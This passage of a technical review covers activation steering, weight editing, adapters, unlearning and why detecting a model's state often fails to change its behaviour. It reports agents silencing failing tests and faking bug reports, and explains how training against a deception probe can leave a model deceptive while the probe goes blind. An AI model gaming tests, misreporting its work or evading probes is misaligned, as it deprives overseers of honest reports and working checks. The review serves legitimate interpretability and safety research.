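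The raw value of α is even less portable, because the length of the residual stream differs between layers and models. Raj also reports a relative strength:

relative strength = |α| × (length of the steering vector) / (average length of the residual stream)

In the three-number example, α = 1 gives 3/9, or about 0.33.

A steering setting that works for one reply may still fail over a long conversation. Serving software stores keys and values, including those computed from steered activations. *Improving Activation Steering* explains that the model reuses them in later turns, so small disturbances build up and the text becomes less coherent. The stored keys and values also complicate switching steering off halfway through a conversation, since they remain until the software discards or recomputes them.

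### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Anyone who can steer a model can also give it an instruction, which is much easier. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) was the first large comparison, testing about a dozen methods on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion weights.

They took 500 concepts for each of two layers per model from the labels of existing SAE features. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote answers that expressed it, and the model's ordinary answers served as the contrast, for a total of 144 training examples. Each method then had to make the model express the concept while answering unrelated instructions. An AI judge gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three:

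score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5 overall. A zero on any of the three ratings makes the overall score zero, so a fluent answer about the Golden Gate Bridge gets zero if it doesn't address the question. For each concept, the researchers tried each method at several strengths on five of the ten instructions, then scored the best strength on the other five.

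Prompting worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. Of the methods that work on activations, only ReFT-r1, which trains a vector for both detection and steering, was competitive with them. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) steered less well than difference-of-means vectors. Those vectors were also among the best methods for detecting concepts, so a good detector was not necessarily a good way to steer. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner) likewise describes SAE features that look similar, though only one of them steers the model.

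AxBench probably suits prompting especially well, because most of its concepts are topics, and it is easy to ask a model to mention a topic. Results from October 2026 fit this explanation. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) introduces a method that beat every other activation method in all 12 comparisons. On AxBench, it scored 75% to 151% higher than a difference of means, but prompting was still better. On tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion, the new method beat prompting in all three models.

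Steering also did better when the task required fine gradations. In *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026) wanted a small Llama model to write an endless story for an art installation based on Joseph Conrad's novella *Typhoon*. The story's intensity was meant to rise and fall along a planned curve. An artist had rated all 529 paragraphs of the novella from calm to hurricane. The researchers computed a steering vector by subtracting the average activation of the stormy paragraphs from that of the calm ones, and trained a probe to estimate intensity.

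Prompting the model with the intended wind force at each step gave a correlation of 0.36 between the plan and the probe's estimate. Steering with a suitable strength for each step raised it to 0.80. An adaptive version, which generated several passages at different strengths and kept the one whose estimated intensity was closest to the plan, reached 0.96. The 0.96 is inflated because the same probe chose and scored the passages. When the artist rated shuffled passages without knowing the plan, the correlation was still 0.88 for the adaptive version, compared with 0.29 for prompting.

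The better control came with worse prose. An AI judge found degeneration, such as drifting away from the story or repeating words, in 44% of passages written with prompting, 50% with no control, 58% with adaptive steering and 65% with ordinary steering. Using a second probe to reject degenerate passages cut the rate by a factor of two to three in the longest-memory setting, but adherence to the plan fell from 0.96 to 0.79. Constantly steering away from degeneration had no measurable benefit.

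Other recent comparisons favour prompting. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) tested pairs of vectors for rival ethical frameworks, which should have pushed a model's answers in different directions. In the OLMo and Qwen models, both vectors in a pair moved the scores for both frameworks in the same direction or left them unchanged, while prompts shifted answers towards the framework they named. A study that tested only one vector from a pair could easily have reported success. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* also found that prompts worked better than vectors at changing whether a model treated a prompt as a test.

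*What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (2026) gave models an occupation through prompting, steering or both, and tracked how well the role lasted over 30 turns. In Qwen, the role faded about as fast under steering as under prompting, even though steering is reapplied at every token. Combining the two gave the strongest start, but the role then faded faster and ended at the same level as with the prompt alone. In Llama, the role was weaker under steering than under prompting throughout, although the vectors for different occupations were stable and easy to tell apart.

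### Does steering get harder as models grow?

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion weights. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a blog post, suggests that the method may fail for larger ones. The post describes an attempt to make Gemma 3 models of several sizes answer "owl" to the question "What type of bird is a caracara?" The correct answer is a falcon. The steering vector was the difference between a model's activations at "owl" and at "hawk" in one short sentence about the caracara.

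At each strength, the author recorded how often the answer contained "owl" and how many of five simple Python problems the model could still solve. The smaller models had a range of strengths that produced the false answer without doing too much damage. The larger ones became incoherent before they gave it. The author tried two more questions on only the three smallest models, and the range of workable strengths again narrowed as model size increased.

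This test is very small, with only five coding problems, so one extra mistake changes the score by 20 points. A vector from one pair of words is also crude. The author suspects that false facts are a particularly hard target too. Larger models may recall a well-known fact through several routes, so a disturbance at one layer leaves enough of them intact for the model to recall it. In the comments, one reader recommended steering at more layers. Another had tested a different method on Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 12 billion weights and saw no clear limit.

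Researchers have also steered much larger models for other purposes. *restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* reports that steering with a single honesty direction raised Llama 3.3 70B's score on MASK, an honesty test, from 53.6% to 81.2%. Vitenko transferred his vector from the 1.7-billion-weight model to others in the Qwen3 family, the largest with 235 billion weights. After he adjusted its strength for each model, the vector cut token use by 30% to 35% on a set of MATH problems at all four sizes, but every model scored 3 to 7 points lower on competition problems.

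These results don't directly contradict the caracara result, because none of the models had to state a falsehood. Anthropic's spider-to-ant swaps come closer to contradicting it, since they did produce wrong answers, and more often in the larger Claude models than in Haiku 4.5. The swaps replaced a concept the model was using at that moment, whereas the owl vector pushed against a fact the model could recall again in later layers.

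The most likely interpretation is that simple vectors become less effective against well-established facts as models grow, while other kinds of steering still work. Gemma 3 may also be unusual. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights and found that results varied substantially between models.

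### Steered activations match no prompt

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, April 2026) proves that steering almost always puts a model into a state that no prompt would produce. The title refers to the function that maps prompts to activations, which would be surjective if every possible activation came from some prompt.

There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, and each produces one activation at a given layer and token. The reachable activations are therefore separate points in a continuous space, with gaps between them. Adding a vector to one of these points would have to land exactly on another, which seems very unlikely. But the steering vector comes from the same model, so the researchers had to rule out that it lines up with the gaps for some systematic reason. Their argument runs as follows:

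1. Take a steered prompt and any other, unsteered prompt. Let *g* be the squared distance between their activations, so that *g* = 0 means an exact match.
2. Treat *g* as a function of the model's weights. If the MLPs use a smooth function such as GELU, *g* is real-analytic, meaning that near any point it equals its own Taylor series. This remains true when the steering vector is a difference of means, because the vector is then just a sum of activations that depend on the same weights.
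3. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw hits with probability 0. It is therefore enough to find one setting of the weights where *g* is not zero, and the researchers construct one.
4. A model with random starting weights thus has probability 0 of producing a match. An earlier result shows that a finite number of training steps doesn't change this. Since the prompts can be counted, the probability that any of them matches is also 0.

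Someone could design a vector to produce a match at one token, but Mishra and colleagues prove that the activations would almost surely differ at the next.

They also searched three open models for prompts that would produce the steered activations. An algorithm that can recover a prompt from its natural activations found no prompt for the steered ones, and the nearest tokens it found did not reproduce the steered behaviour. Filling the prompt with examples of the behaviour did not produce matching activations either.

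However, the theorem rules out only an exact match, so even a difference in the tenth decimal place would count as a failure. It gives no minimum distance between a steered activation and the nearest natural one. It also doesn't prove that prompts can't produce the same behaviour, since different activations can lead to the same words. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026), added text reproduced the behaviour of a "reply in German" vector almost perfectly without reproducing its exact activations. Mishra and colleagues therefore claim more than they prove when they write that no real prompt exhibits steered behaviour.

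A researcher who makes a model misbehave by changing its activations has not shown that a user could do the same with prompts. The only way to find out is to test prompts as well. For an open-weight model, the misbehavior is a risk in its own right, because anyone who downloads the model can change its activations too.

Researchers sometimes steer a model to learn what it would do if it believed something else. Auditors do this when they suppress a model's awareness of being tested. Steering may also change the model in ways that no real situation would, so the resulting behaviour is stronger evidence about real use if a prompt conveying the same belief also produces it.

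## Changing the weights of a trained model

Steering lasts only while software applies it, so a developer who wants a new fact or corrected behavior to persist across all conversations has to change the model's weights, preferably without repeating the original training. Orgad and colleagues think of targeted changes as maintenance, useful for fixing bugs, updating policies and responding quickly to new failures.

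### Overwriting one fact

The best-known targeted method is rank-one model editing (ROME). Meng, Bau and colleagues used it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to change how GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, answered a factual question. For example, they could make it answer that Seattle's Space Needle is in Paris.

They first looked for where the model recalls such facts. They added noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Then they restored one clean activation at a time. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6, so they chose to edit an MLP.

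ROME treats the MLP's second matrix, *W*, as a store of keys and values. The key *k* is the list of neuron activations that the matrix receives, and the value *v* is the vector it adds to the residual stream. An edit has three steps:

1. Record the neuron activations at the last token of "Space Needle" after 50 short random openings, and average them to get *k*.
2. Search for a vector *v* that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. A second term in the loss keeps the model's predictions for "Space Needle is a" close to the originals, so that the model still treats it as the same kind of thing.
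3. Change the matrix so that *k* now produces *v*:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The term v − Wk is the difference between the wanted output and the current one. *C* comes from a sample of Wikipedia text and records which patterns of neuron activity are common. Including its inverse reduces the edit's effect on the patterns most common in ordinary text.

A small example shows how an edit can affect other facts. Suppose *W* returns every vector unchanged and *C* is ignored. The key is (1, 1) and the wanted value is (3, 1), so the gap is (2, 0). The formula gives a new matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), which turns (1, 1) into (3, 1). It still returns the perpendicular key (1, −1) unchanged, but it turns (1, 0), which overlaps with the edited key, into (2, 0). If a second edit restores the output for (1, 0), the first key returns (2, 1), which reverses half of the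 first edit's change.

"Rank-one" means that the whole change is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. It can still alter every neuron in the layer, because each column of *W* is one neuron's output vector and the edit shifts all of these vectors along the same direction, Λ, by different amounts. This fits Shone and Dunlap's finding that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. The edit also does not work in reverse. A question about the landmarks of Paris does not produce the Space Needle key, so the new value cannot enter the answer.

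On a standard test with 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the wanted answer 22.2% of the time before editing and 99.8% after ROME. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so this score is weak evidence that ROME is better. Meng and colleagues rely more on a harder test that uses deliberately false statements. On that test, only ROME both carried the edit over to new wordings and left other facts unchanged. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) examines whether tracing a fact helps to choose which layer to edit.

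### Many edits, and edits to whole concepts

A developer who maintains a model this way would make thousands of edits, and the small example suggests why that is risky. Each new edit disturbs earlier ones whose keys overlap with it, and the disturbances add up. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) addresses a worse problem, in which a model collapses during a sequence of edits, and proposes a revised version of ROME called r-ROME. It also argues for testing an edited model on ordinary tasks. The three usual measures are whether the edit worked, whether it holds for paraphrases, and whether neighbouring facts survived, but a model could pass all three and still have become worse at summarising a document.

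Edits also leave evidence in the weights. ROME adds a multiple of the same vector to every row of the matrix, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this regularity to identify the edited layer and the kind of fact changed. Someone who downloads a model could therefore check its weights for tampering that talking to the model would not reveal.

Other researchers have tried to remove a whole concept. PISCES, the method in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025), splits the vectors stored in MLP weights into interpretable features and deletes the ones that belong to the concept. In tests on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, it reduced accuracy on the target concept to as low as 7.7%, a modest improvement on the leading alternatives. It improved on them more in preserving other knowledge, by up to 31%, and in resisting attempts to bring the concept back, by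 up to 38%. These figures are all best cases, so typical results will have been weaker.

### Low-rank adapters

Neither kind of edit helps much with changes that can't be stated as a fact or a concept, such as a better manner with customers. Developers make these changes by fine-tuning the model on examples. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which means about 16.8 million numbers for a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

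A low-rank adapter (LoRA, the method used to train activation oracles) leaves that matrix alone and trains two thin ones beside it. With rank 8, *A* has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and *B* has 4,096 rows and 8 columns:

output = Wx + B(Ax)

Together, *A* and *B* contain 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many as the original matrix. *B* normally starts at zero, so the adapted model is at first identical to the original. The product *BA* is added to the original weights, like ROME's update, but it can have rank 8 instead of 1 and comes from gradient descent instead of a formula. An adapter for four such matrices in each of 32 layers has about 8.4 million numbers and takes up 17 MB at two bytes each, compared with 14 GB for a model with 7 billion weights.

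Because adapters are small, a server can swap them while it is running. It keeps one copy of *W* in memory, computes Wx for every request, and adds B(Ax) using the adapter selected for that request. Two customers can get differently trained models from the same processor at once, and a new adapter can be installed by copying a few megabytes, without a restart. The developer can also add BA to *W* permanently, which saves the extra computation but makes swapping harder. Swapping adapters in the middle of a conversation has the same flaw as switching off steering, because the stored keys and values still come from the old version.

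A small adapter can have a large effect on behaviour. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), a rank-128 adapter trained on one narrow, harmful dataset gave an agent a misalignment score of 70.71. Further fine-tuning on harmless answers lowered the score to 40.79, and steering helped less. Unlike further training, deleting the adapter restores the original model exactly, provided the adapter is still a separate file.

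Shone and Dunlap compared neurons in fine-tuned models with the same neurons in the base versions and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons learned in pretraining. This may partly explain why a model can be fine-tuned with so few extra parameters.

### Fine-tuning with the unwanted trait switched on

Fine-tuning often changes a model in ways the developer didn't intend. For example, training on friendly answers may also make a model flatter its users. One remedy is to induce the flattery from outside the model during training, so that the weights don't have to change to produce it.

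Preventative steering uses persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025. These are steering vectors for character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that software can extract one using only a description of the trait in words. A hook adds the vector to the residual stream throughout fine-tuning, and the developer removes the hook afterwards.

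Adding a trait during fine-tuning can keep the weights from learning it. Suppose, as a simplification, that the data fit best when the amount of the flattery direction is 5, and the model starts at 1. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights to supply the missing 4. If the hook supplies 4, the loss doesn't push the weights along that direction, and the model returns to 1 when the hook is removed. If the hook supplies only 3, fine-tuning changes the weights to supply the remaining 1.

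Chen and Arditi recommended the method because it preserved scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested for other effects. They fine-tuned three models on data showing either sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement) or hallucination (making things up), with steering strengths from 0 to 3. Then they measured how strongly the models showed the trait and how often they complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard set of attacks.

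| Model | Trait in the data | Trait expression at strength 3 | HarmBench success at strength 0 | HarmBench success at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |
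| Qwen2.5 14B | Hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Without the vector, fine-tuning raised trait expression from 4–34% in the original models to 89–100%. The vector only partly prevented this increase, and barely did so for hallucination in Llama. MMLU scores varied by no more than 2.1 points across the vector strengths tested in any one series, and the text stayed coherent. A developer who checked only MMLU scores and coherence would have missed the large changes in how the models handled harmful requests.

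Most of those changes were improvements, but the vector may not have made the models safer than they had been. The hallucination data seem to have weakened the models' refusals, and Tang and colleagues suggest that the vector mainly counteracted this damage. For sycophancy, the larger Qwen model's HarmBench result did not change, but its compliance with unsafe prompts on another benchmark, XSTest, rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single training run without a confidence interval, so a small difference such as Llama's rise from 8.2% to 11.9% could be due to chance, but the hallucination results are too large and consistent for chance to explain.

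Subtracting the vector from the original models at run time brought trait expression below 6%. But those models had never been trained on the trait data, so this doesn't show that ordinary steering would have repaired the fine-tuned ones.

### Removing a direction, and screening the data

Concept ablation fine-tuning removes the unwanted direction during training instead of adding it. A hook takes the direction out of every activation at a chosen layer, using the same calculation as in steering. The gradient passing back through the hook also has no component along that direction, so strengthening the concept at that point would not reduce the loss. The developer switches the hook off once training ends.

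This method suits a dataset that teaches a useful skill along with a bad habit, provided the model can learn the skill without the concept. However, the model may also represent the habit along a second direction, or rebuild it in a later layer from other information. A developer can find out whether this has happened only by testing the finished model's behaviour with the hook off.

It is also possible to act before any training, by screening the data. For each example, the software measures the average amount of a trait's direction in the activations for the given answer. It then does the same for the answer the model would have written itself, and subtracts:

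score = projection of the answer in the data − projection of the model's own answer

If the answer in the training data scores 6 for sycophancy and the model's own answer scores 2, training on the example probably pulls the model towards flattery. If both score 6, the question itself tends to produce flattery and training on the example changes the model little. The developer deletes or rewrites the examples where the training answer outscores the model's own by the most. The calculation needs no gradients, but it can only find traits for which somebody already has a direction, and the developer may discard examples that were valuable for other reasons.

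Other internal measurements can also be useful for screening training data. Orgad and colleagues describe influence functions, which estimate how much each training example helped or harmed a model's performance. In a 2025 robot-learning project, researchers used them to find harmful demonstrations and reached state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data.

### Counterfactual reflection training

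Anthropic's work on the J-space led to a less direct method. If a model reasons silently with representations of things it might say, then changing what it would say when asked to reflect should also change how it behaves when nobody asks. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests this prediction on Claude Haiku 4.5:

1. The researchers took 10,000 tasks from Anthropic's reinforcement learning environments, let the model work on each, and stopped it at a random turn. In some cases it had already done something undesirable, such as disabling part of a program to silence a failing test.
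2. They added a question, for example "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. The model wrote a reflection of two to four paragraphs with the help of 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave.
4. They deleted the principles from the text and fine-tuned the model on the result, calculating the loss only on the reflection.

The model never trained on better actions, and the later tests included no request to reflect. In the first test, the model continued 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and faked one, and it had to write a progress report. On a scale where 0 means admitting the fabrication and 1 means presenting it as real, training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. The second test had 100 role-plays with a hidden instruction to deceive the user. In one, a legal assistant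 was told to exaggerate risks to win larger fees. The score in this test fell from 0.38 to 0.05, almost entirely because the model more often refused and told the user about the instruction.

After training, the Jacobian lens showed more words like "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" while the model was still reading the test prompts. To test whether these mattered, Gurnee and colleagues removed the corresponding directions. On the fabrication test, the trained model's score went back up to 0.22 while the original model's stayed at 0.25, so nearly all of the benefit disappeared. The deception result is less clear because both models got worse. The trained model's score rose from 0.05 to 0.23 and the original's from 0.38 to 0.48. The gap shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25, so most of the benefit on that test must depend on something else.

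The ablation links the improvement to these directions, at least for fabrication. It does not show that the interruption and the question were necessary, since other kinds of training on texts about honesty might have strengthened the same directions.

### Training against a reading tool

Any method that combines training with internal measurements may make those measurements unreliable. If a developer adds a deception probe's score to the loss, the optimiser can lower the score by making the model less deceptive, or by moving the representation of deception to a direction the probe doesn't read. Both reduce the loss equally well, and the second may require a smaller change to the weights. In the second case, the developer would have a model that is still deceptive and a probe that no longer detects it. Penalising bad plans in a model's written reasoning carries the same risk.

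The usual reply is that the tool can be left out of the loss, so that the gradient doesn't reward the model for scoring well on the tool. In preventative steering, the loss depends only on the fine-tuning text, not on any probe score. In counterfactual reflection training, the loss covers only the written reflection, and the researchers applied the lens after training.

This answers the strongest version of the worry, but some pressure to fool the probe can remain. A developer who trains eight models and releases the one with the best probe score is also selecting for models that fool the probe. Choosing one of eight conveys at most 3 bits of information, far less than a gradient at every training step, but the developer may make such choices many times. Concept ablation is more exposed to this problem, because the model has to fit its data without the removed direction and may find a substitute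 that a probe for the original direction would miss. It is sensible to keep at least one reading tool, and some behavioural tests, out of both training and model selection.

### Unlearning that hides knowledge

Unlearning is fine-tuning that should leave a model as if it had never seen part of its training data. Developers hope to use it to remove hazardous knowledge, such as how to break into computer systems. Retraining without the data would achieve this exactly but is too expensive for a large model, so practical methods approximate it. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the text to forget, negative preference optimisation (NPO) does so in a more restrained way, and representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the activations for such text towards a random direction.

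In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models that had undergone unlearning for WMDP-cyber, a multiple-choice test of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They concluded that most of the methods "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it". The figures below come from a Chinese news account of the study, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). Some models scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing, when they had to choose A, B, C or D. The researchers then dropped the letters and compared the probabilities the models gave to the text of each answer. In 14 of 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

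Examining the neurons revealed two ways in which answers were hidden. In some models, text about cybersecurity disrupted the computation, like the trigger of a backdoor. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test seem to belong to this group. With gradient ascent, NPO and two other methods, the answer formed about halfway through the layers, and later neurons suppressed it just before the output. According to 凤凰网, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons in some of the models was enough to return suppressed answers to first place. For two methods, removing a single direction from the activations raised the share of correct answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

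These figures show that a low score on the ordinary test is poor evidence that the knowledge was removed. They don't measure how dangerous the models remain, because recognising the right answer among four is easier than planning an attack.

Internal tests can mislead as well. In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) taught two small models the birth cities of invented people, then made them "forget" 48 of these people. He also made two groups of models for which he knew the right verdict. He trained the first group without ever teaching them about the 48. In the second, he froze the lower layers during unlearning, which guaranteed that the facts were still there. He could hardly distinguish the two groups by questioning them, but he could with linear probes.

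Two internal tests that had both passed this check gave opposite results on real unlearning methods. In the larger model, probes recovered the city from 11–17% of activations after NPO and 10% after RMU, compared with 10% in a model that had never learned it, so by this measure the facts were gone. But when he retaught the models the facts about half of the forgotten people, they also improved on the other half, much more than a never-taught model would have. Since the cities were random, the models couldn't have inferred one person's from another's. After RMU, this improvement was even larger than in the model that had not unlearned anything.

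The output probabilities also revealed the unlearning. A GPT-2 model that was never trained on facts about these people typically gave the correct city a probability of about 1 in 8,000. After NPO, the typical probability was below 1 in 100 trillion, far lower than ignorance of a person's birthplace would explain. NPO also lowered the probabilities for people whom no model had learned about, so general damage explains part of the drop, but the probabilities fell further for the forgotten people. The test doesn't require access to activations, but it does require a matching model trained without the facts, and few developers of large models could afford to train one.

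In a controlled study, Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) found that forgetting that had seemed successful looked less secure once researchers reworded the questions and used strategic prompts. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) introduces LOCUS, which changes weights only in the parts of a model that cause the unwanted ability. The ability still came back under both steering and a short period of retraining, though more slowly than with the alternative methods that allowed the strongest recovery.

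*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) nevertheless classes RMU and NPO as erasure. It counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger can recover it without changing the weights, even if light fine-tuning can bring some of it back. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as removal. For a closed model, where users can only send text, hiding the knowledge well may be enough if the company keeps testing new prompts. Hiding it is much weaker protection for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model can fine-tune it or reset the neurons that suppress the answers.

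## Why detecting a state is often not enough to change behaviour

Suppose a model refuses to answer a question whenever its activation along one direction reaches a threshold. One activation is 10 units long and falls 3 units short of that threshold. A researcher who knows the direction can make the model refuse by adding 3 units along it.

A researcher who has only a detector might push the activation along the detector's direction. How much this helps depends on the cosine of the angle between that direction and the one that produces refusal, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. With a cosine of 0.12, a push of 3 units moves the activation only 0.36 units towards refusal. Moving it 3 units towards refusal takes a push of 3/0.12 = 25 units. Nearly all of that push goes in directions unrelated to refusal and may disturb something else. It is also 2.5 times as long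 as the activation itself, and steered models usually break down with much smaller pushes.

The detection-intervention gap is the difference between how well researchers can detect a state and how well acting on it changes behaviour. The gap can be wide even when the detector is excellent. Suppose two numbers in an activation tend to be higher for true statements than for false ones, and vary independently within each group. The first is 2 higher on average, with a standard deviation of 4 within each group. The second is only 1 higher, but its standard deviation is 0.1. The best linear detector weights each number by its average difference divided by its variance, which gives 2/16 = 0.125 and 1/0.01 = 100, so it relies almost entirely on the second number. If the model's later layers use only the first, shifting the activation along the detector's direction will barely change behaviour.

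### Code fences and invented countries

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) compared two behaviours of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. One was a formatting habit. When asked for JSON, a common data format, Gemma always wrapped it in code fences, the marks that set off a block of code. The researchers subtracted the unembedding row for the fence from the row for the opening brace, the character that starts clean JSON. The resulting vector separated activations with fences from those without, and adding it in layers 20 to 25 removed every fence while the answers stayed valid and correct. The added vector was only 0.6% as long as the activation. None of 100 random directions had any effect.

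The other behaviour was making things up. Gemma received 50 questions about things that do not exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 about real things. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe told the two groups apart with an AUROC of 1. AUROC is the share of pairs, one example from each group, that a detector ranks correctly, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One attention head could also separate obscure real things from famous ones, so the model was probably not just reacting to odd spellings. Gemma still invented answers to about 70% of the questions about nonexistent things.

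To steer the model, the researchers built two directions from the unembedding matrix. The detection direction contrasted cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" with confident ones such as "Paris". The refusal direction contrasted words such as "No" and "cannot" with words such as "Yes". The cosine between the two directions was 0.12. Steering along the detection direction lowered the rate of invented answers from about 70% to about 40%. A second detector, the difference between the average activations for fake and real questions, had a cosine of −0.06 with the refusal direction. It also separated the two kinds of question perfectly, but steering with it made the model refuse less often. Amplifying a sparse autoencoder feature for unfamiliar names by up to 50 times had no effect on refusals.

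In 2,304 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so Galeone and colleagues treat 0.12 as a weak but real alignment. They found values from 0.12 to 0.20 in four models. The word lists may explain much of this alignment. Both directions favour "I" and oppose "The", but one favours "It" and the other opposes it. If the rows for all the words were perpendicular and equally long, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11 in every model, because the lists were the same.

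The researchers then rotated the detection direction by 15 degrees towards the refusal direction:

new direction = cos 15° × detection + sin 15° × (the part of refusal perpendicular to detection)

This raises the cosine with refusal from 0.12 to 0.37, which should triple the effect by the reasoning in the worked example. On new questions, refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones, such as the "Treaty of Valmora". Only one of 55 real questions drew a false refusal. However, these figures compare the rotated vector with no steering, not with the unrotated detector. The only test that compared angles used 20 fake questions, of which Gemma refused 12 without steering, 17 with the unrotated detector, 18 after a 15-degree rotation and 16 after a 90-degree one. Steering with the rotated vector therefore recovers part of the missing behaviour,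 but the rotation may have added nothing.

The worked example does not fit this result. A 90-degree rotation makes the push almost parallel to the refusal direction, so it should have been about eight times as effective as the detector, but it was no better. With 17 refusals out of 20, there was little room for improvement, but the other results also contradict the example. It assumes that a detector has one direction, but the two detectors of fake entities had a cosine similarity of only 0.11. It also assumes that the output depends on one known direction, but a push has to pass through later layers and compete with whatever else is in the activation. For the Norlandia question, a late layer predicted "Nor", the start of the name, with a probability of about 99%, and removing the detection direction from the activation hardly changed that probability.

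Galeone and colleagues found that the cosine between the detector and the steering vector does not predict which behaviours respond to steering. For code fences, the cosine between a detector built from activations and the steering vector was also near chance, although steering worked perfectly. Format had seemed perfectly aligned only because the same vector had served as both detector and steering vector. Llama 3.2 1B had a cosine of 0.20 and refused every fake question without any steering, while the larger Gemma 2 9B had a cosine of 0.13 and resisted steering.

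One proposal is to ask instead whether the vector that steers a behaviour also detects it. The fence vector had an AUROC of about 1, and the refusal direction had about 0.7 on fake entities. This comparison covers only two behaviours, and the test is of limited use for prediction because it requires a vector that already steers.

### From the best detector to the best steering vector

The worked example does better when the detector and the steering vector come from the same data. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole series of directions between the two, using this formula:

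direction = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ × mean difference

Here Σ describes how the activations vary within each group, *I* is the identity matrix and λ is a number we choose. In the earlier example with two numbers, λ = 0 gives the weights 0.125 and 100, which make the best detector. With λ = 16 the two weights are equal, and with λ = 1,000 their ratio is close to 2 to 1, as in the plain difference of means.

They tried 14 settings on three models with 8 to 12 billion weights. A stronger push usually increases every effect, so they compared directions at strengths that produced the same side effect, measured by how much the model's next-word probabilities changed on 200 neutral sentences. For both truthfulness and sentiment, detection was best at a low λ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while steering was best closer to the difference of means. On truthfulness, the best detector shifted the model's preference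 for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best setting for steering was either the same as the best setting for detection or closer to the difference of means.

The gap also appeared for sentiment when Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for detection and steering. At first, the best detectors had steered about as well as the difference of means, but the detector was given the first 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24.

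They also predicted each direction's effect from its cosine with the difference of means and how hard they could push along it before side effects reached the permitted limit. Across the 14 directions, the predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 to 1.00, but the individual values were less accurate. For truthfulness in Gemma, the predicted effect of a direction near the best detector was 0.33 of the full effect, and the measured effect was 0.64. So a cosine can be informative if one of the two directions is already known to steer and both describe the same contrast. Galeone and colleagues compared directions from different sources, which is probably why their cosines predicted so little.

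### Four hundred triage cases

The gap matters most when a model makes mistakes that its own activations could help to catch. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave two models 400 patient messages and asked whether each contained a hazard that required action, such as a drug interaction or an overdose. Doctors had classed 144 as hazardous and 256 as harmless. Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the hazards (45%), and Steerling-8B, which routes its computation through 33,732 named concepts, detected 51 (35%). Yet a linear probe on Qwen's activations had an AUROC of 98.2% for distinguishing hazardous from harmless messages.

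The researchers then tried four ways to correct the missed hazards. The table gives the best result for each. The Steerling row covers only messages written by doctors.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off hazard concepts in Steerling | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | Random concepts: 26 corrected, 29 lost |
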